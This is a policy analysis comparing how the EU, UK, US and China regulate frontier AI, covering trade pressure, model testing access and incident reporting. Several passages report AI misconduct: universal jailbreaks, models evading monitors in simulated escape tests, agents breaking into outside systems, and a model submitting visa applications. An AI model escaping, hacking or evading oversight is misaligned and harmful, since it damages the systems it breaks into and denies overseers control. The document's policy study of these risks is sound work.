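The US government attacked Europe's digital rules throughout this period. Vice President JD Vance criticised "excessive" regulation in February 2025. That August, President Donald Trump threatened additional tariffs and limits on access to American chips for countries whose digital taxes or rules he considered discriminatory. In December 2025 the US Trade Representative threatened fees and restrictions on European service companies. It named Mistral, which had asked Brussels for a pause, among the European firms that benefit from access to the American market, making Mistral a possible target of retaliation.

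On 23 December 2025, less than three weeks after the Commission fined X, the State Department barred five Europeans from entering the United States. One was Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had accused Sam Altman of blackmail in 2023. The others ran groups that campaign against online hate and disinformation, including the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which later estimated how many sexual images Grok had made. The State Department accused the five of pressing American platforms to censor Americans. Its complaint concerned the DSA and online speech and had little to do with the AI Act's rules on model safety.

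In July 2026 the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under the Digital Markets Act. Soares reports that Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said it would pay "a very big price". This case was not about AI safety either, but the Commission oversees Google and several other developers under all of these laws, so a trade threat over one law could affect the others.

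Washington's best argument is that the laws can burden American companies most, even though they apply equally to companies from every country. Their thresholds mostly catch American companies. Fines depend on worldwide turnover, so a penalty can be based partly on sales in the United States, and the money goes into the EU's budget. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek are harder for regulators to reach than OpenAI or Google, so the laws can weigh most heavily on the foreign companies that cooperate.

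This shows that the burden is unequal, but not that the EU discriminates. American companies dominate frontier AI, so any law on the most capable models will mostly affect them. Mistral has the same duties when its models meet the same thresholds. American companies also use European law against each other, as OpenAI did over WhatsApp. The US government is in a weak position to complain about foreign interference in the AI market after its export order cut off European customers of Anthropic.

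### Whether the pressure changed any decision

The Commission's public decisions give little sign that it backed down on AI developers. It opened its investigation of Grok a month after the visa bans. It then ordered Meta to readmit rival chatbots to WhatsApp, designated ChatGPT a search engine and sent the first information requests under the AI Act, the last two within weeks of Trump's threat over the Google fine. In the omnibus, lawmakers also refused to pause the model rules, the part of the proposed delay from which American developers had most to gain.

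European companies and several EU governments also wanted the high-risk rules postponed, so the delay can be explained without American influence. Washington may have made the Commission more willing to listen to them, but the official reasons for the law, late standards and missing authorities, would probably have been the same without US pressure.

Pressure could still have affected decisions that outsiders can't see, such as how large to make a fine, when to make an announcement or whether to open a case. The slow designation of ChatGPT and the lack of urgent measures against X over Grok both have ordinary explanations, but a Commission worried about tariffs might have made the same choices. The Commission also negotiates trade with Washington, which makes such influence difficult to rule out. If it opens formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic under the AI Act, it will be acting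 against two American companies in the middle of that dispute.

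## National approaches compared

Under the AI Act, the European Commission supervises frontier models, but national governments in the EU still decide how much testing expertise to build, whom to prosecute and which developers to support. Outside the EU, the same companies face different rules. The United Kingdom can test a new model only if its developer agrees. California and New York mainly require developers to publish their safety plans and report incidents, while China requires registration before a public launch.

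### Testing by agreement in the United Kingdom

The British government founded the AI Security Institute, originally called the AI Safety Institute, in November 2023 to find out what the most capable models can do before their public release. The institute has more than 100 technical specialists, whereas The Next Web counted 36 people in the AI Office unit that evaluates frontier models. The leading developers have voluntarily given the institute early access to their models.

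Testers at Britain's AI Security Institute try to break a model's safeguards and measure how much the model could help someone attack a computer network or make a biological weapon. If they find a weakness, the developer can fix it before release. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities this way. Several other national institutes use its free testing software, Inspect.

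In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the institute said it had found a "universal jailbreak" in every system it tested. A universal jailbreak is a way around a model's safeguards that works for almost any harmful request. These had become harder to find, taking an expert about 10 minutes with one model and more than seven hours with another released six months later. Models had also become much better at hacking, completing about half of the institute's apprentice-level tasks, up from about a tenth in early 2024.

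The institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, from December 2026, is less encouraging. Models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, which leaves their developers less to check. Testers also told models to escape from weak simulated test environments while a monitor watched only their actions. Recent models evaded the monitor more often than older ones had. After the summer's escapes at OpenAI and Anthropic, these findings are a good reason for governments to test models themselves instead of relying on a company's monitoring.

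The institute cannot compel a company to share a model before release. If a company declines, the institute can test the released product as a customer would, but by then the public has the model, and the testers must contend with the same safeguards as customers.

### The White House request

In September 2026 the UK AI Security Institute lost early access to some American models because of a White House request. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) relays a Politico report of 24 September that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had tested them. A senior official explained the request by saying, "Because they're American companies". The White House also wanted to secure American systems before foreign partners received the models.

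A short delay for that purpose is defensible, because a model that finds software flaws is most dangerous to people who have not yet fixed them. But the British and American testers were looking for the same dangers, so the request deprived the United States of a useful second opinion.

Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute. According to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, this was the second time in a month that the company had declined to submit a model.

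The White House then reversed its position. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that American developers could share models with the institute again, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the institute regained access after 17 days, which is the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. The wait was probably longer for Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic had held that model back before the Politico report appeared.

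On 12 October the British minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed to Parliament that the institute was testing the latest generation of models. His only example was Google's Gemini 4 Argon (Narayan, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). The reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, so the example does not show that either company had resumed sharing. The American decision allows them to share but does not require them to.

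Narayan said that keeping this access had taken weeks of talks at the United Nations in New York and at a gathering of AI developers that the King hosted in Scotland. The EU's AI Office could, in theory, have sent the companies a formal decision instead.

### Britain's promised law

In July 2024 Keir Starmer's new government said it would seek legislation to place requirements on developers of "the most powerful artificial intelligence models", as ThePrint reported. No such bill followed. The King's Speech of 13 May 2026, which listed the government's planned laws, again left it out (Jones, 2026, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*).

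The UK government became more willing to legislate after AI agents broke into outside systems in the summer of 2026. *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported that by early September ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threaten national security. In October Narayan, by then a member of Andy Burnham's cabinet, promised to "legislate wherever necessary" in his speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026).

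The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then in the House of Lords, protects essential services such as hospitals, energy and drinking water. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) said the government would consider using the bill to cover loss of control of AI systems and the reporting of near misses, incidents that could have caused serious harm but did not. The German-language wiki showed that the EU's reporting rules leave out near misses, so covering them would be a real improvement.

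A week later, on 19 October, the government tabled an amendment. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment is meant to help establish how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. The government is then to consult industry and introduce secondary legislation, which ministers write under powers given by Parliament.

Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the clause much more broadly. She says it would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and punish those that refuse. The clause could cover a developer as a "critical supplier" if, for example, a British energy company used the developer's model. Smith complains that the government introduced these powers at the last stage when Parliament could seriously change the bill.

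"Quietly" is a little unfair, since Narayan had told Parliament a week earlier that he was considering changes to the bill. But he had mentioned near misses and shared lessons, not inspections of foreign developers. Smith is also right about scrutiny, because if the details are left to secondary legislation, Parliament has to vote on the power before it knows how ministers will use it.

The amendment did not satisfy the MPs who follow the subject. On 18 November, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reported in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that the UK still had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. The report lists ten gaps, including the lack of legal powers to access models, make companies report incidents and halt a deployment. It recommends a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, along with narrower laws on known risks. The committee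 also wants an international convention on AI safety, which the UK could promote when it chairs the G20 in 2027.

### The attempt to leave models to self-regulation

France, Germany and Italy once wanted the EU to rely on companies' promises too. In November 2023, near the end of negotiations on the AI Act, their governments circulated a joint paper on "foundation models", roughly what the Act now calls general-purpose models. According to Reuters, which saw the paper, they supported "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" and opposed what they called untested norms.

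Under their proposal, each developer would have published a model card, a short document describing what a model can do and where it fails. A European body could have checked the cards, but developers would have faced no penalties at first. The governments argued that the danger comes from how people use AI and not from the technology itself, so the law should regulate uses such as hiring or medical diagnosis.

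But a company that builds a hiring tool on somebody else's model cannot see the training data or remove a dangerous ability from the weights. Only the developer can do either, yet under the joint paper the developer would have had the lightest duties.

Industrial policy explains much of the proposal. France and Germany had their own AI developers, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, and both companies warned that strict rules would help American competitors, who could afford more lawyers. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who had become a Mistral adviser and shareholder, campaigned against binding duties. In February 2024, weeks after the negotiations ended, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft. Some members of the European Parliament felt that France had misled them about the need to protect an independent European champion.

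The three governments lost on the main point, because the final Act places binding duties on model developers, backed by fines. The Code of Practice did grow out of their idea, but a company that doesn't sign it must still obey the law.

### France, Germany, Italy and Ireland

France has continued to support Mistral. The state investment bank Bpifrance is among its investors, President Emmanuel Macron told television viewers in 2025 to download its chatbot instead of ChatGPT, and the armed forces have a framework agreement to use its models. In January 2025 France founded a national institute for evaluating AI, INESIA, which is a network of existing bodies, including the cybersecurity agency and the computer science institute Inria, and has no legal powers. A French developer therefore deals with a government that is its investor, customer and tester, which is one reason to leave enforcement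 of the AI Act to Brussels.

Government support for AI has not made French prosecutors more lenient. Their case against Elon Musk and his companies goes further than anything British or Irish regulators have done over Grok. Nothing in the case suggests that Musk's competition with Mistral influenced the prosecutors.

Germany has strong technical expertise in its Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), which publishes advice on attacks against language models. The country has been slower to implement the AI Act. Member states had to designate their authorities by 2 August 2025, but the German cabinet did not approve a bill to do so until February 2026, partly because of the early election in 2025. The bill gives the main role to the Federal Network Agency, which regulates telecoms and energy. Most German action against AI developers has come from state data protection commissioners,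 such as those in Berlin and Hamburg, who did not need a new law to act.

In September 2025 Italy became the first EU country to pass a broad AI law of its own. The law makes it a crime, punishable by one to five years in prison, to harm someone by spreading a deepfake of them without their consent. It also requires parental consent for children under 14 to use AI. It adds no duties for developers of general-purpose models beyond those in the AI Act.

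The Italian law gave the main AI Act tasks to the government's digital and cybersecurity agencies, not to the Garante, Italy's most assertive regulator, which had acted against ChatGPT and DeepSeek. The Garante must therefore keep using data protection law against AI developers, and the Court of Rome has shown how easily it can lose jurisdiction over a case to Ireland.

Ireland is in the most awkward position because the American technology firms it hosts and regulates provide many of its jobs and much of its corporate tax. Critics have long suspected its Data Protection Commission of going easy on them. The commission did impose the largest fine in the GDPR's history, €1.2 billion on Meta in 2023, for sending Europeans' data to the United States. But on AI training it has relied on talks, undertakings and inquiries that are still open. Ireland divided the work under the AI Act among 15 existing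 authorities and planned a new national office to coordinate them. It also chaired the Council of the EU in the second half of 2026, and the Council agreed its position on AI training and the GDPR that October.

Many other countries were later. By March 2026, more than seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had notified the Commission of their single point of contact for the Act, according to a European Parliament research service briefing reported by the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The figure may overstate the delay, since a government can choose its authorities before notifying the Commission. The delay matters little for the supervision of frontier models, which is the AI Office's responsibility, but more for people harmed by a product built on a model, who in most cases depend on a national authority.

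### State laws and federal improvisation in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Developers of these models must report critical safety incidents. Those with over $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and regularly send the state summaries of their risk assessments for models they use internally. The state relies on publicity and on penalties for breaking these rules, and has no power to demand access to a model or forbid its release.

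New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. Illinois passed its own version in July 2026 and became the first state to require annual independent audits, which start in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster noted in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Audits could make the frameworks more useful, because outsiders learn little from a published promise if nobody checks whether the company keeps it.

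The United States has no general federal law on frontier AI, but the federal government can intervene quickly. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order creating a voluntary 30-day window for national security agencies to examine models with strong hacking abilities. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) stressed that the order did not let the government block a launch. Six days after that article, the Commerce Department used export controls to force two Anthropic models off the market.

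Federal incident reporting is similarly improvised. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) traces the first action of a new White House task force to a model that Anthropic was testing. The model had submitted one visa application on the State Department's website in May and 19 in August, none of which went any further. On 9 October the task force announced that AI companies must report security incidents and fix them, but it named no penalty, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026). A company whose products have been switched off under export rules may comply anyway.

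It is also unclear who is liable when an agent breaks into somebody's computers. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a debate over whether the existing computer crime law, consumer protection rules or a new statute should apply. That law mostly punishes intentional access, and OpenAI did not intend its agents to attack Hugging Face.

Members of Congress have proposed several answers, none of them law by early December:

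- Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would require developers to be able to throttle or shut down any model that cost at least $100 million to train, according to The Next Web. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, writes that the government could also order a shutdown or restrictions.
- Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler would set security standards for AI agents (Sabin, *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents*, 2026).
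- Senator Ed Markey would create a federal board to investigate cyberattacks by AI, as Johnson reports in *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (2026). This resembles the independent accident investigators that Küsters wants for Europe.

Three newer proposals go further, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and Senator Adam Schiff's would also require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. If Congress passed a requirement like that, American law would be stricter than the AI Act, which does not require approval before release.

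### Registration in China

China regulates AI mainly as a service offered to the public. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company whose generative AI service could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration, the national internet regulator. In practice, it must complete both before launching the service.

The assessment follows a national standard. The company prepares at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, and at least 90% of the answers in a sample must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. The risks include discrimination, false information and violations of privacy, but political content comes first. A model with excellent hacking skills can therefore pass if it avoids forbidden subjects.

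China's rules do not apply to models that developers are still researching or do not offer to the public there. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not offer their chatbots in mainland China, so registration mainly affects Chinese companies. DeepSeek needed the Chinese regulator's acceptance, and later refused to properly answer questions from Italy's regulator, the Garante.

### One break-in under five sets of rules

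Suppose a developer with €20 billion in annual turnover is testing an unreleased model. The developer already sells other models and has signed the EU's Code of Practice. The model escapes, breaks into a software company's servers and copies private code, but nobody is hurt. The table applies each jurisdiction's rules as if the developer operated there.

| Where | Whom the developer must tell, and how soon | Can the authority test the model? | Can it stop the release? | Maximum penalty |
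|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | The AI Office, within 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, if the Act covers the model | Yes, if the Act covers the model | Yes, if the Act covers the model | €600 million (3% of turnover) |
| UK | No AI authority | Only if the developer agrees | No | None under an AI law |
| California | The Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days, if it is a "critical safety incident" | No | No | $1 million per violation |
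| New York, from 2027 | A new state office for AI, within 72 hours, under a similar condition | No | No | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat |
| China | The Cyberspace Administration, within 4 hours, if the incident is serious enough and affects the developer's own network | A security assessment comes before any public launch | Yes, for a public service | 10 million yuan (about €1.25 million) for the worst cybersecurity failures |

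The EU has the strongest powers and by far the largest fine, but all of them depend on whether the Act covers a model during testing, which is disputed. California defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained a frontier model or started to, so its law clearly covers unreleased models. On this one point, the Californian law suits the summer's escapes better than the European one.

California loses much of that advantage because it defines an incident narrowly. All but one of the categories require death, injury or a catastrophe. The exception covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that clearly raises the risk of catastrophe, but it excludes behaviour that a test was designed to provoke. A developer could argue that its model was taking a hacking test and that the test was designed to provoke hacking. If that argument succeeds, neither the 15-day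 deadline nor a fine applies.

China's four-hour deadline comes from general rules on cybersecurity incidents, which apply to companies as operators of their own networks. The deadline looks the strictest, but the rules fit the victim of the break-in better than the company whose model caused it. The Chinese regulator could still keep the model from the public, but it would base that decision on the chatbot's answers, not on the escape.

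In Britain, the developer would probably tell the AI Security Institute about the break-in to maintain good relations. If the stolen files contained personal data, the software company would also have to notify the ICO, normally within 72 hours. The same deadline applies in the EU under the GDPR. A European regulator could therefore hear from the victim before it hears from the developer, provided the victim notices the break-in. Two of the three organisations that Anthropic's models broke into had not noticed.

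The fines are hard to compare because they apply to different offences. A €600 million fine would require a serious breach of the AI Act, while a Californian developer could owe $1 million for filing a report late. Still, no American state fine would trouble a company of this size, and the publicity after a missed report would be a greater deterrent.

### Voluntary or compulsory access

Until September 2026 the case for voluntary access looked strong. The British institute tested Mythos before almost anyone else outside the United States, while the EU, which could rely on a law, waited five months for access through ENISA. Companies also have practical reasons to cooperate with the institute. Its staff can find faults the developer missed, and it cannot fine the developer for them, which probably makes engineers more candid than they would be with the AI Office.

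The EU's delay is weak evidence against forcing developers to cooperate, because the Commission had no power to do so until 2 August, and nobody yet knows how well that power works. The September interruption is stronger evidence against relying on developers' goodwill. The White House cut off the institute's access without a law or even a formal order, by asking companies that were free to agree.

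A legal duty would have helped in that situation, because Anthropic could have told the White House that British law required it to hand over the model. The duty would have helped less against a binding order like the one in June. Anthropic would then have had to choose between two governments, and an American company would almost certainly obey its own.

Companies can also avoid a national duty by not launching in that country, which is Smith's main worry. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. These figures are weaker evidence than she thinks, because Britain had no frontier AI law and its rate was still almost two thirds of the EU's. Something other than the AI Act must therefore explain many of the delays. Data protection law, which is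 nearly the same in both places, is a likely cause. Some companies may also delay British releases so that they can launch in Britain and the EU together.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri instead want the institute to depend less on early access. They suggest that it should help private British testing firms grow, and that it should do more research on ways to verify what AI companies and agents do. Both would be useful, but private firms need a developer's permission too, and they would have even less influence over the White House than the institute does.

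The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out that voluntary access also does not guarantee that a company will act if the institute considers a model more dangerous than the company does. The institute can only advise, so in a serious disagreement the developer decides whether to release the model.

Narayan defended the institute in his October speech by recalling the factory inspectorate of 1833. Parliament had already passed laws to protect children in mills, he said, but they achieved little because the state lacked the means to enforce them. It's a good argument for employing experts, and the EU, with its small safety team, should take it seriously. But the inspectors of 1833 also had the right to enter a mill without the owner's permission. Britain could give its institute a similar right to examine any model offered in the country, to be used only if a developer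 refuses access.
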